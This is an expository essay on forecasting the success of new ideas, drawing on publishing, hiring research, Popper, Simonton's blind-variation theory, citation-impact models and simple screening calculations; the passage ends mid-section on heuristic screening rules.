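# Can the success of new ideas be predicted? Forecasting, chance and intuition in innovation

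## What is being predicted, and what counts as a hunch

People who choose which new ideas to back have to forecast their success before results exist. Publishers do this when they read manuscripts, investors when they hear pitches, and public agencies when they rank research proposals. Management researchers call this kind of choice *screening*. Economists, psychologists and management scholars study how accurate such choices are, how much of the outcome is luck, and whether an experienced person's hunch does worse than careful comparison.

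The best-known case is *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, by the then unknown Joanne Rowling, which a London literary agent sent to publishers in 1996. Twelve turned it down, according to *How ‘Harry Potter and the Philosopher’s Stone’ got published*, by Rowling's biographer Smith (2022). Then Bloomsbury, a ten-year-old firm new to children's books, bought it for £1,500 and printed 500 hardbacks. The book has since sold more than 120 million copies. The number of refusals is in doubt. Bloomsbury's chairman, Nigel Newton, counted eight when Lawless interviewed him in *Revealed*. Rebecca McNally, a later publishing director there, told Fulleylove in *The Enduring Magic of The “Harry Potter Effect” 20 Years Later* that the twelve publishers are one of the book's "many legends".

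The story doesn't clearly show that experts cannot pick winners, though people usually tell it for that purpose. Acar and West (2021), in *When an Educated Guess Beats Data Analysis*, use it to introduce a survey of managers, arguing that no earlier data could have shown what such a novel book was worth. Two publishers turned the book down without judging it to be bad. At Transworld, the person who would normally have read the manuscript was off sick, and it lay in a tray until the agency asked for it back. HarperCollins liked the book but ran out of time to prepare a bid. Bloomsbury accepted it without predicting its success. Barry Cunningham, the editor who bought it, told Rowling at the end of their first lunch that there was no money in children's books.

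A larger problem is that we can't judge the editors without knowing which other manuscripts they refused that year and having some idea of how those would have sold. Little, Brown's editorial director told Thomson, in *Looking for diamonds in the slush pile*, that the firm received 3,000 unsolicited manuscripts a year and probably took on one. In HuffPost's *The Real Reason Why Publishers Miss Good Books*, Andrew Franklin of Profile Books put the ratio at 20 to 30 refusals for every title signed, and admitted missing *Freakonomics*. An editor who considers 500 manuscripts and signs 20 refuses 480 a year. If 479 of those would have flopped, the editor has a superb record with one famous mistake, but if 50 would have sold well, the editor is bad at the job. The Potter story fits either case equally well, and nobody can tell which is true because most refused manuscripts never go on sale.

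### Four questions a forecast can answer

"Will it succeed?" combines several questions. Someone considering the electronic book in 1990 could have asked whether it was possible to build a light, readable screen at an acceptable price, and when that would happen. They could also have asked which version would win, a dedicated reading device, a telephone or a computer, and how much money it would make.

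A forecaster can be right on one of these questions and ruined by another. An investor who foresaw the device exactly but backed it ten years early would still have lost the money. The errors are also measured differently. Whether something is possible has a yes-or-no answer, while errors in timing are measured in years. A guess at which version will win has to do better than chance, which depends on the number of rivals. Worth has no upper limit, so a forecast of it can be too low by a factor of a thousand. Cunningham was right that children would respond to Harry Potter but badly wrong about the money. McNally said of the firm's expectations that what people then thought of as a successful first children's book "was nothing like what actually happened".

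### Measuring a forecast

The *base rate* is the share of all ideas of a given kind that succeed. Publishing has unusually good figures because the US government sued to stop Penguin Random House, the largest American publisher, from buying a rival. In *United States of America v. Bertelsmann SE & Co. KGaA* (2022), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that only 35% of books make a profit.

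How far to trust even a good judge's approval depends on the base rate, the share of candidates that would succeed. Suppose a reader approves 90% of the books that would make money and 10% of those that would not. Out of 100 ordinary published titles, about 35 of which make money, the reader approves about 38, and some 83% of those make money. If the same reader judges 3,000 unsolicited manuscripts, only one of which is any good, the reader approves about 300, at most one of them correctly.

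*Predictive validity*, written r, is the correlation between a judgment made in advance and the later outcome, where 0 means no predictive value and 1 means perfect prediction. Research on hiring gives a sense of scale because psychologists have spent decades comparing assessments of applicants with their later performance at work. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put the average validity of structured interviews at 0.42, the highest on their list. Unstructured interviews reach 0.19 and years of experience 0.07. If judgments and outcomes both follow a bell curve, the chance that the higher-rated of two candidates performs better is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. This gives 64% for structured interviews, 56% for unstructured ones and 52% for years of experience, so even the best method in this well-studied field gets more than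 a third of such pairs wrong. The practical benefit of a method also depends on how many candidates there are and how widely they differ.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. If an editor is well calibrated, 30% of the books given a 30% chance will make money. Calibration is separate from validity. If 35% of all the books make money, an editor who gives every book a 35% chance is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between them. Another editor, who gives half the books an 80% chance and the rest 40% when the true rates are 50% and 20%, is far too optimistic but still sorts them usefully.

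The merger trial offers a rough real example. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia called publishers' sales estimates "reasonably reliable", because books with high advances (sums paid to authors up front against royalties) tend to sell well. Yet the government's economist testified that more than 85% of contracts for anticipated top sellers never earn back the advance. Advances seem to be a better guide to which books will sell more than to how much they will earn. But an advance that isn't earned back doesn't necessarily reflect a bad forecast, because an advance is partly a bid against rivals, and publishers begin to profit at around 70% of the earn-back point. The correlation between advances and sales also overstates how well publishers predict. Stephen King told the court that a book which a big publisher "really gets behind" will probably succeed on some level, and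 a publisher that has paid a large advance has a strong incentive to promote the book.

Outcomes are *skewed* when a few ideas yield most of the total value. In the court's figures, 350 of every 1,000 books make money, and the top 4% of those, 14 books, generate 60% of the profit. On average, each of the 14 earns 36 times as much as each of the other profitable books. A screener who rejected those 14 but judged the other 986 correctly would be 98.6% accurate and yet lose 60% of the profit. The share of correct calls is therefore a poor measure of skill when outcomes are skewed.

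*Range restriction* is the weakening of a measured correlation when outcomes are visible only for ideas that passed selection. Suppose a score correlates 0.50 with later success among all applicants, and a funder accepts the top quarter by that score. The correlation among those accepted drops to about 0.27, because their scores differ much less (again assuming bell curves). Anyone who studied only the funded projects would conclude that the score hardly predicted success. One psychology department made it possible to check this effect by admitting doctoral students without regard to their scores on the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. *Validity of the GRE without Restriction of Range* reports correlations of 0.55 to 0.70 between those scores and later performance, well above the usual figures, though it covers only 138 enrolled students in a single programme.

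Statisticians can correct a correlation upwards for range restriction, but this correction is easily misused. Sackett and colleagues showed that hiring researchers had for decades applied large corrections to studies with little restriction. With newer data and fewer such corrections, the estimated correlation for unstructured interviews fell from 0.38 to 0.19. A weak correlation among funded ideas therefore does not show whether the judges are skilled.

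### Risk, uncertainty and the word "random"

All these measures require a set of similar cases to count. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Knight (1921) proposed using "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure, as in roulette or a life insurer's mortality tables, and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Economists now call the second kind Knightian uncertainty. Knight based a theory of profit on this distinction. He argued that competition should eliminate any gain that everybody can calculate, so lasting profit requires outcomes whose probabilities nobody can measure.

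Publishers try to turn uncertainty into risk by looking up "comps", earlier titles that resemble the new one, and projecting sales from those. The projection depends on which titles they count as similar. In the BBC's *Harry Potter and Me* (2001), Rowling's agent recalled that publishers found the book too long and disliked its boarding-school setting, which they thought politically incorrect. Both objections were sensible readings of the comps. Another editor might have chosen different comps and reached a different probability, and no data would have shown who was right. For a list of a thousand titles, the 35% holds well enough to plan on, so a chief executive can treat the whole list as risk, while an editor with one strange manuscript faces uncertainty.

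Markus Dohle, then the head of Penguin Random House, testified at the same trial that "Success is random. Best sellers are random," as Bekiempis reported in *Vulture*. This seems to conflict with the judge's finding that sales estimates are fairly reliable, but the judge's finding may describe most books, and Dohle's remark the few that sell more than anyone expected.

The word "random" also has two meanings. The order of a shuffled pack of cards is fixed, and it is random only in the sense that nobody at the table can foresee it. A player who glimpsed the bottom card would do better. Radioactive decay, on the standard account in physics, is undetermined, so no further information would tell anyone when a given atom will decay. Most of what people call random in innovation is presumably of the first kind, though some of it may depend on details that no one could ever collect, such as which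 reader is off sick in which week. A poor forecasting record shows that those forecasters could not foresee the outcome, but it is harder to tell whether anybody could have.

### Intuition, analysis and rules

*Analysis* is the deliberate comparison of options using stated reasons and data, as when an editor uses a profit-and-loss sheet to compare expected sales with costs. *Intuition*, also called a hunch or gut feeling, is a fast judgment that the person making it cannot fully explain. A *heuristic* is a simple, explicit rule that ignores some information. Acar and West list several, including tallying (choosing the option with the most points in its favour), following the majority, and following the most experienced team member.

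Real decisions mix these. When the American publisher Scholastic bid for Harry Potter, the editor Arthur Levine's boss kept asking him, "Do you love it this many dollars?" until the figure reached $105,000. The strength of Levine's feeling set the price. Newton gave the sample chapters to his eight-year-old daughter, Alice, who came downstairs glowing and nagged him for more. This was closer to a market test with a sample of one than to a hunch.

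Psychologists also use "heuristic" to mean an automatic mental shortcut. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, a 2009 paper by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, gives an example. Told that a student named Julie read fluently at four, most people guess that her university grade average is as impressive as her early reading. They answer the easy question of how impressive her reading was instead of the hard question of what grades she got. Their guess is too high because early reading predicts grades only weakly. This shortcut is a kind of intuition, whereas a tallying rule is an explicit procedure that anyone could write down for a stranger to follow.

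Unlike a coin toss, a hunch can carry information. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but who at first could not say how. Researchers identified the cues by going through particular cases with the nurses. Some of the cues were not in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers then taught the cues to new nurses. The example fits the definition of intuition that Kahneman and Klein take from the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon, "nothing more and nothing less than recognition" of a pattern stored in memory.

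A hunch is less consistent than a rule. In a 1970 study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a statistical model to each clinician's judgments, then compared the accuracy of the clinician and the model on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate, even though each one used only its clinician's own habits of judgment, because it applied them the same way every time. The gap in accuracy therefore measures the noise in human judgment.

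Kahneman and Klein give two conditions for trusting a hunch. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, and the judge must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Fire commanders and nurses meet both conditions. Stock pickers fail the first, because the price already reflects any useful public information. An environment can be regular even when outcomes are uncertain. In poker, for example, good bets improve a player's results over time even though many of them lose. Feedback can also mislead. An early twentieth-century physician had frequent hunches about which patients would develop typhoid, and they came true because he felt the patients' tongues with unwashed hands and spread the disease.

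Confidence cannot replace the two conditions. As a young assessor of officer candidates in the Israeli army, Kahneman felt sure he knew how each would turn out, and he still felt sure after results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no validity. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, report a consensus since the 1990s that this kind of expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

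The first condition is hard to check. Kahneman and Klein infer that long-range political forecasting is impossible because experts did no better at it than newspaper readers, but the experts would also have failed if useful cues existed and nobody had found them. This seems to have happened in baseball, where scouts with ample practice overlooked important variables and were swayed by players' looks. Where cues are weak, a consistent formula often does better than a person. In a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, formulas did better than experts in 63, about as well in 65 and worse in 8.

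The second condition is the hardest to meet when screening new ideas. At the profit rates given in the merger trial, an editor who signs 20 books a year will see one of the big earners about every three and a half years, or eight or nine in a thirty-year career. The editor waits a year or more to learn how each book did, and seldom learns how a refused book would have done. A publisher's own backing also helps to make its predictions come true, as the physician's hands did. Editors get faster feedback on smaller questions, such as whether a child who has read one chapter asks for the next. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven skill is normal among professionals. For example, a financial analyst may judge well whether a firm will prosper but have no skill at telling whether its shares are underpriced.

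## Arguments that innovation is partly random

Practice cannot improve a hunch when there are no cues to learn. Several writers have argued that part of innovation offers no such cues, so no expert, formula or machine could predict it.

### Popper on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper put forward the most sweeping argument of this kind in 1957, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He was attacking "historicism", his name for theories that claim to have found laws of history and use them to foretell its next stage, as Marx foretold the fall of capitalism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets the argument out in five steps:

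1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. We therefore cannot predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theory of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism therefore collapses.

Only the two premises, steps 1 and 2, matter for innovation. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because resources were finite and the population was growing. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and limiting births, and that knowledge changed the outcome.

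Popper found the second premise convincing in itself, because "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". Anyone who could have explained in 1900 exactly how to build a television would thereby have invented it, and television would have been part of the knowledge of 1900. Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* recounts that he said he had one, which he published only in 1982. It was meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can use scientific methods to predict its own future results.

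Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second premise is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later and do not know now, nobody has it now. The essay compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The objection seems logically right. People have made many discoveries that nobody anticipated, as the essay accepts, but we know this from the historical record, and only that record can show how common such discoveries are.

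Even if the argument is sound, it rules out very little of what funders and investors try to do. It implies that nobody can state the content of a discovery before someone has made it, but people can still foresee the outline. Mises Wire notes that some people early in the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to make a set. People can also forecast a rate of progress. Someone in Malthus's day who projected a steady rise in crop yields would have forecast better than he did, without foreseeing a single new fertiliser. Such projections can fail if a trend breaks, but logic does not rule them out. Popper himself allowed for conditional forecasts, in which certain developments follow under certain conditions.

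Ranking existing ideas is even further from what Popper ruled out. An editor does not need to predict the contents of a manuscript that has already been written. A funder assessing a research proposal has a slightly harder task, because the result of the research is future knowledge in Popper's sense. But the funder can give the project a 30% chance of working without claiming to know the result, and can be well or badly calibrated like any other forecaster.

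McDonough also points out that a published forecast can defeat itself because it adds to what people know. Capitalists could read Marx, learn what he thought would bring them down and change their practices. Similarly, a convincing report that a technology will succeed can attract rivals and money, which changes when the technology arrives and who profits.

### What "blind" means

In a 1960 paper, the psychologist Donald Campbell described creative thought as *blind variation and selective retention*, in which people produce ideas without knowing which will prove useful, then test them and keep those that work. Campbell did not cite Darwin, although many readers took his account for Darwinism applied to the mind. The philosopher Alexander Bain had published a similar trial-and-error account in 1855, before Darwin published his theory.

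Campbell gave examples of blindness but no exact definition. Simonton (2022) gives one in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*. He has defended the theory since the 1980s, though he now thinks he distorted it for much of that time by calling it Darwinian and by treating "blind" as "random". His definition uses three numbers between 0 and 1 to describe one person's idea. The initial probability, *p*, is 1 if the idea comes to mind at once and close to 0 if it takes a long time to appear. The utility, *u*, measures how useful the idea turns out to be. The third number, *v*, measures how well the person knew that utility beforehand, with 0 for ignorance, about 0.5 for an educated guess and 1 for full expertise. An idea is blind to the extent that *v* is close to 0.

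From these Simonton builds two products:

creativity = (1 − *p*) × *u* × (1 − *v*)

sightedness = *p* × *u* × *v*

A creative idea must therefore be original, useful and surprising. A mathematician who solves a quadratic equation with the standard formula thinks of it immediately, and it works as expected. *p*, *u* and *v* are all 1, so sightedness is 1 and creativity is 0. An original, useful and half-expected idea, with *p* = 0.1, *u* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.5, has a creativity of about 0.41.

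Blind ideas need not be random. When James Watson was working out how the four bases of DNA pair up, he knew that one of four combinations had to fit, and he tested them with models. Simonton puts *v* at about 0.25 for each combination. Someone who searches a field for a fossil square by square is systematic but still blind, because no square looks more promising than another.

Critics such as the psychologists Robert Sternberg and Robert Weisberg objected that inventors are experts who know a great deal about what is likely to work, so they don't try things at random. Simonton replies that blindness comes in degrees. An idea with *p* = 0.5, *u* = 1 and *v* = 0.5 scores 0.25 on both creativity and sightedness, so it is equally guided and blind. He also agrees that experts discard most bad ideas without considering them. No modern chemist would explain a reaction by phlogiston, the substance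 that chemists once thought escaped from burning things. But ruling out phlogiston doesn't show which of the remaining explanations is correct, and Simonton's theory is about what people do when their expertise can no longer guide them.

The reply works partly because Simonton's definition of creativity includes the factor (1 − *v*), so a highly creative idea must be largely blind, whatever inventors actually do. Simonton concedes that the theory can look like a tautology and that anyone who rejects his definition can also reject the theory. Popper's second premise has much the same weakness.

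But researchers can test the theory. If creators are blind, they should produce many useless attempts, their attempts should not steadily improve, and they should sometimes return to a version they had put aside. Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* show that he made surplus attempts and returned to earlier versions. Simonton accepts that single cases cannot confirm the theory, and calls for a large, representative sample of well-documented creative episodes. He says the theory would be false as an account of exceptional creativity if highly creative people usually got their best ideas on the first try.

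The number *v* represents what the creator knows, and a screener may know more or less. A publisher, for example, may know better than the author what readers will buy. But if even specialists cannot see the value of surprising ideas in advance, a judge's record on routine ideas will overstate that judge's accuracy on surprising ones. Simonton also expects less blindness in physics than in the arts, because physicists agree more about what counts as good work. If he is right, forecasts should be better for physics papers than for novels.

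### When scientists publish their best work

If creators cannot tell which of their attempts will succeed, the surest way to have more successes is to make more attempts. In the 1980s Simonton developed this idea into what he later called the *equal-odds rule*, which holds that the ratio of successes to attempts does not depend on the number of attempts. A scientist who publishes 100 papers should have on average five times as many successes as one who publishes 20, but each paper should be no more likely to succeed.

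Simonton now warns against using the rule to test Campbell's theory, because a published paper contains many ideas that have already survived the author's selection, and because other people judge its success. He still thinks that people who produce more will have more successes, but he sees no reason why the ratio of successes to total output should stay constant, and several later studies have challenged the claim that it does. The rule is still interesting to funders, who care more about finished work than about passing thoughts.

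Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied when in their careers scientists publish their most successful work. They followed 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years, and counted the citations each paper received in its first ten years. A physicist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any other, a pattern they called the *random-impact rule*. Frank Wilczek won the Nobel Prize in physics for his first paper, while John Fenn won the chemistry prize for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

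Scientists are known for doing their best work young, and most of the physicists published their top paper in the first 20 years of their careers. To find out why, Sinatra and colleagues shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers and left the publication dates alone. The shuffled careers peaked at the same time as the real ones, so the timing of the peak reflects how many papers physicists publish at each stage. An individual late paper is as likely to be the top one as an early paper. This rule also held in six other disciplines, including biology and economics.

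Sinatra and colleagues then asked whether luck alone could explain the differences between physicists. Their first model drew the citations of every paper from the same distribution, so prolific physicists differed from others only in having more draws. The model reproduced the random timing of each physicist's most-cited paper, but it wrongly predicted how that paper's citations rise with the number of papers the physicist publishes. It also failed to explain why physicists with one extremely successful paper tend to have other successful ones.

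Their second model fits much better. A paper's citations equal *Q* × *p*, where *Q* is a personal factor that stays roughly constant through a career and *p* (not Simonton's *p*) is the luck of the project, which has the same distribution for everybody. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had *Q* values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49, so the same project would earn the first nearly seven times as many citations as the third. For 95% of the 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, *Q* changed no more between the first and second halves of their careers than chance would produce.

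By their estimates, the variance of luck on a logarithmic scale is 0.93 and the variance of *Q* is 0.21, and the two are uncorrelated. *Q* therefore accounts for about 18% of the variation in citations between papers, and luck for the other 82%. If every physicist's *Q* were known exactly, the correlation between predicted and actual (logarithmic) citations for single papers would be about 0.43, close to the correlation between structured job interview ratings and job performance.

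Whole careers are easier to forecast, because luck averages out over many papers. Sinatra and colleagues could estimate a physicist's *Q* to within about 10% from their first 20 papers. They used it to predict the physicist's *h-index* (the largest number *h* such that *h* of a scientist's papers have at least *h* citations each) 20 papers later. The true figure was within two standard deviations of the prediction for 71% of the physicists. *Q* was also better than total citations or number of papers at identifying Nobel laureates. Publishing more helps mainly those with a high *Q*. A physicist with a *Q* of 1.2 needs at least 100 papers for one to reach 30 citations, and doubling the number of papers adds only about seven citations to the best one. A physicist with a *Q* of 10 can expect the best of 100 papers to get about 250 citations, and doubling the number of papers adds more than 50.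 A funder who believes the model would give more weight to the applicant than to the project.

But "luck" here covers everything that differs between one scientist's papers, including the topic, the quality of the experiment and the abilities of the co-authors. An informed reader might be able to judge some of these before publication. Under the random-impact rule, a paper's place in the sequence of a scientist's work doesn't help predict its success, but other information might.

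Range restriction probably also exaggerates the share of luck, since everyone in the sample had lasted 20 years in physics and those who left early may have tended to have a low *Q*. Counting only ten years of citations may also miss some successes. *Measuring impact in research evaluations* (2014) gives the example of William Shockley and Hans Queisser's 1961 paper on solar cells, which attracted few citations at first and later became one of the most cited in its field.

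It is also unclear whether *Q* measures ability. Sinatra and colleagues say that it might reflect a scientist's education, institution or field. In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, Simkin (2021) reads *Q* as a measure of talent and doubts that they needed it to reject pure luck, because he thinks nobody held the luck-only model they rejected. He describes another way for chance to produce fame. A scientist writing a paper picks up a few papers at random, cites them and copies some of their references. Papers that already have citations get copied more often, so a few become famous whatever their merit. In its basic form, however, this process does not explain why the same few scientists should write many of the famous papers.

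Later work limits the random-impact rule. *Hot streaks in artistic, cultural, and scientific careers* (2018), by a group that included Sinatra and Wang, found that a person's three most successful works tended to come close together. Most artists, film directors and scientists had a *hot streak*, a period in which their work was well above their usual standard, and usually only one. They did not produce more during the streak. It could begin at any point in the sequence of works, which is why the single best work still appears to fall at random. The personal factor is therefore less constant than the 2016 model assumed, and a recent success is some evidence that the next work will be good too. A 2021 follow-up by some of the same researchers found that streaks tended to start when people who had been trying varied styles or topics settled on one.

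Incentives may matter too. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) covers 11 years of the careers of university faculty, lined up by the year in which each received tenure (a permanent post). The timing of their most cited papers was not random, although it was in each of the comparison samples, where careers were not lined up by tenure. Apparently a pattern that is invisible in careers as a whole can appear once researchers know which event to line them up by.

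### When luck is a missing component

Scientists themselves sometimes credit chance. *Measuring impact in research evaluations* reports that 17 (8.3%) of the scientists who wrote commentaries on their own highly cited papers mention some kind of serendipity. The true share may be higher, because a study of 33 major biochemistry discoveries in which serendipity was crucial concluded that few scientists tell "it like it was" when chance is involved.

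In *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2016) suggest what such luck consists of. They treat innovation as collecting components and combining them into products. A component can be an object such as a touch screen, a skill such as programming in Python, or a routine such as registering customers. Its *usefulness* is the number of products a person can make with it, given the other components they already have.

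Suppose a workshop could eventually stock 100 kinds of part. A battery goes into 10 products, each of which needs one other part. A gear goes into 40 products, each of which needs three other parts. With half of all the parts in stock, the chance of having the one part that a battery product needs is ½, but the chance of having all three parts that a gear product needs is only about ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. The average number of products that each makes possible is then roughly as follows:

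| Parts in stock | Products with the battery | Products with the gear |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 75 | 7.5 | 17 |
| 100 | 10 | 40 |

The battery is far more useful than the gear in a small workshop, but the gear overtakes it when the workshop has 50 parts and is far more useful in a large one. Neither the two parts nor the recipes change.

Fink and colleagues prove that when the stock of components grows from *n* to *n′*, the average number of products with *s* components that a given component makes possible grows by a factor of about (*n′*/*n*)^(*s* − 1). When the stock doubles, the average number of two-component products it makes possible doubles, and the average number of four-component products increases eightfold. Components that belong mostly to complex products therefore rank low at first and rise later.

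They looked for such crossovers in three sets of data: 79,258 English words made from 26 letters, 56,498 recipes made from 381 ingredients, and 1,158 software products made with 993 development tools. Words had very few crossovers, recipes had some and software had many. In the case of words, the most useful letters for someone who has only seven are nearly the same as for someone who has the whole alphabet.

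A kitchen with all 381 ingredients can make more recipes with cayenne (7,950) than with cocoa (4,801). But a kitchen with a third of the ingredients can make fewer with cayenne, about 40 (0.5%), than with cocoa, about 86 (1.8%). Cayenne recipes use 10.6 ingredients on average and cocoa recipes 7.2, so the smaller kitchen is more likely to lack an ingredient that a cayenne recipe needs.

Fink and colleagues think many stories of serendipity describe a rise in a component's value that could have been foreseen. Suppose someone buys a gear early, for no particular reason, and years later it has become the most valuable part in the workshop. The buyer would probably call this luck, but a person who had foreseen the change would have bought the gear on purpose. Alexander Fleming's early work on the enzyme lysozyme, for example, seemed of little value until other pieces were in place, such as the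 sulfa drugs, which showed that safe antiseptics were possible. Fink and colleagues point out that the opposite also happens, though English has no word for it. Every component that rises in rank overtakes another, which somebody had invested in.

Fink and colleagues compared a short-sighted strategy, which always picks the component that is most useful now, with a far-sighted one, which picks the component that will be most useful at some later stage. With letters, the two did about equally well. With recipes, the short-sighted strategy could make twice as many as the far-sighted one at first, but half as many later. With software, the short-sighted strategy could make ten times as many products early on, but the far-sighted one could again make more in the end. They conclude that a start-up with little money is right to bring out a simple product quickly, while a firm that can survive a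 few years of low income should collect components for complex products.

They also conclude that strategy beats intuition, but this follows from their assumption that intuitive choices are arbitrary. In their introductory example, three children build toys from Lego bricks, and the child who follows a hunch picks bricks arbitrarily and builds the fewest toys. In the data, they compare strategy with acquiring components in alphabetical order. Neither resembles the hunches of the neonatal nurses, which drew on real signs of infection. An experienced engineer's feeling that gears will be useful one day may be the kind of foresight that makes strategy succeed in the model.

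The forecasting method is also least reliable early on, when forecasts would be most useful. A collector can apply the growth rule to the products already within reach, without knowing the rest of the recipe book. But a workshop with 25 parts can make only 0.6 products with the gear on average, and often it can make none. Applying the rule then gives a forecast that the gear will never be useful. The model also fixes the recipe book in advance and counts every product equally, whereas a real inventor doesn't know which combinations will work, and in markets such as publishing a few products earn most of the money.

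These arguments make it very likely that chance plays a large part in which ideas succeed, but they don't establish how large. The only figure among them, the 82% for physics papers, counts as luck everything about a project that the scientist's *Q* leaves out. As the crossover model illustrates, some of that might be foreseeable to a person who knew which components were coming. How much of success is due to chance depends on who is forecasting and what they know. To measure it, researchers have to compare forecasts with outcomes, or have the same products compete several times, as some have done with songs, and see whether the same ones win.

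## Calculations and simulations of what prediction is worth

A forecast can be useful even when luck decides most of the outcome, because a funder choosing among several ideas only has to do better than a random pick. The gain over a random pick depends on the validity of the forecast, the number of ideas and how widely they differ in value. In the simplest case, a short calculation gives the size of this gain.

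### The gain from backing the top-scored idea

Suppose a funder scores *n* ideas and backs the one with the highest score. Assume that the ideas' values and scores both follow bell curves and correlate at *r*, and that the values have standard deviation σ.

1. Rescale the scores so that they average 0 and have a standard deviation of 1.
2. An idea with score *s* is then worth, on average, r × *s* × σ more than the average idea. With r = 0.3, an idea that scores two standard deviations above average is only 0.6 standard deviations more valuable.
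3. The highest of *n* scores averages *m*(*n*), the expected maximum of *n* independent draws from a standard bell curve. For ten ideas this is 1.54.
4. The expected gain over a random pick is therefore r × *m*(*n*) × σ.

The table gives the gain in standard deviations of value.

| Ideas scored | Multiplier *m*(*n*) | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
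| 5 | 1.16 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 |

A perfect forecaster, with r = 1, would gain the whole multiplier, so r is the share of the possible gain that a real forecaster captures. Weak forecasts therefore look more useful when judged by r than by the share of variation they explain. In the physics model of Sinatra and colleagues, a funder who knew each scientist's personal factor exactly would capture 43% of the possible gain, although that factor explains only 18% of the variation. Scoring 100 ideas instead of 10 raises the gain by only 63%.

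Trying ideas can work better than scoring them. A funder who picks two ideas at random, tries both and keeps the better one gains 0.56 standard deviations. A funder who scores ten ideas with r = 0.3 and tries only the top one gains 0.46, and would need an r of about 0.37 to match trying two at random. Combining the methods, by scoring ten ideas with r = 0.3, trying the top two and keeping the better one, raises the gain to about 0.93.

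This comparison assumes that trials are quick and cheap, and that the funder can tell from the results which idea is better. A chef can cook two new dishes in an afternoon and taste both, but a publisher who brings out two novels to see which sells must pay for both and wait a year. Trials can also mislead. If the result of a small pilot has a correlation of only 0.5 with the idea's eventual value, the gain from trying two ideas falls by half, to 0.28.

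The calculation also assumes that value follows a bell curve, but the values of new ideas are usually much more skewed. If instead the logarithm of value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, the top 4% of ideas account for about 60% of the total value, the same concentration as among the profitable books in the Penguin Random House trial. If a score correlates 0.3 with the logarithm of value, the top-scored of ten ideas is worth on average about 2.2 times as much as a random one. Trying two random ideas and keeping the better one yields on average 1.8 times the value of a random idea, and can never yield more than twice that value, because the better of two ideas cannot be worth more than both together. With these numbers, scoring is therefore better than trying two ideas, the reverse of the result when value itself follows a bell curve.

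Skew also makes a useful score look useless. The same score would correlate only 0.08 with monetary value, because a few enormous successes dominate the calculation. The gain would also be hard to notice in any single choice. The typical top-scored idea would be worth about two and a half times the median idea, but the average idea is worth over seven times the median, so most picks would still be worth less than the average idea. A funder would need to make many picks to get the average gain.

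All this assumes that the score works as well for the best ideas as for ordinary ones. Simonton's theory of blind variation gives some reason to doubt that.

### When analysis is worth its cost

The same formula shows when careful analysis is worth more than a hunch. Both are ways of scoring ideas, so the benefit of analysis is the difference between the two gains. Analysis pays only if

(r of analysis − r of hunch) × *m*(*n*) × σ > extra cost + cost of delay

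Suppose a publisher is choosing one of ten manuscripts whose profits have a standard deviation of £50,000. If the editor's hunches have a correlation of 0.2 with profits and a full sales analysis has one of 0.3, the analysis is worth 0.1 × 1.54 × £50,000, or about £7,700. At £500 a manuscript it costs £5,000, so it is worth doing. But if it takes a month, and a rival has a one-in-five chance of buying the chosen book in that time, the publisher loses up to a fifth of the £40,000 it expected to make from the book. A loss of £8,000 would cancel the gain from the analysis.

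The rule doesn't depend on the absolute level of accuracy. Analysis with an r of 0.6 is a waste of money if the editor's hunch already has an r of 0.6. If hunches don't predict success at all and the stakes are large, even analysis with an r of 0.1 can be a bargain. Follow-up studies of expert judges have measured some of these correlations. A decision maker can also combine a hunch with an analysis instead of choosing between them.

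The cost of analysis grows in proportion to the number of ideas, but the multiplier grows slowly. With 100 manuscripts, the publisher's analysis would cost £50,000 and be worth about £12,500. It makes more sense to narrow a large pile with a quick method and analyse the few ideas that remain. Companies seem to do this. *Fast and Frugal Heuristics for New Product Screening* (Jetter and Albar, 2013) cites an estimate that firms need 3,000 raw ideas to get 300 into the pool they formally consider, and managers make most of those early cuts on their own judgment.

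### Simple rules for a first cut

Jetter and Albar wanted to know how much accuracy a company loses by making that first cut with a simple rule. Companies keep almost no records of ideas they dropped at this stage, so they invented 52 projects, 21 successes and 31 failures, and rated each on seven criteria, such as profitability, risk and market attractiveness. They then applied three rules:

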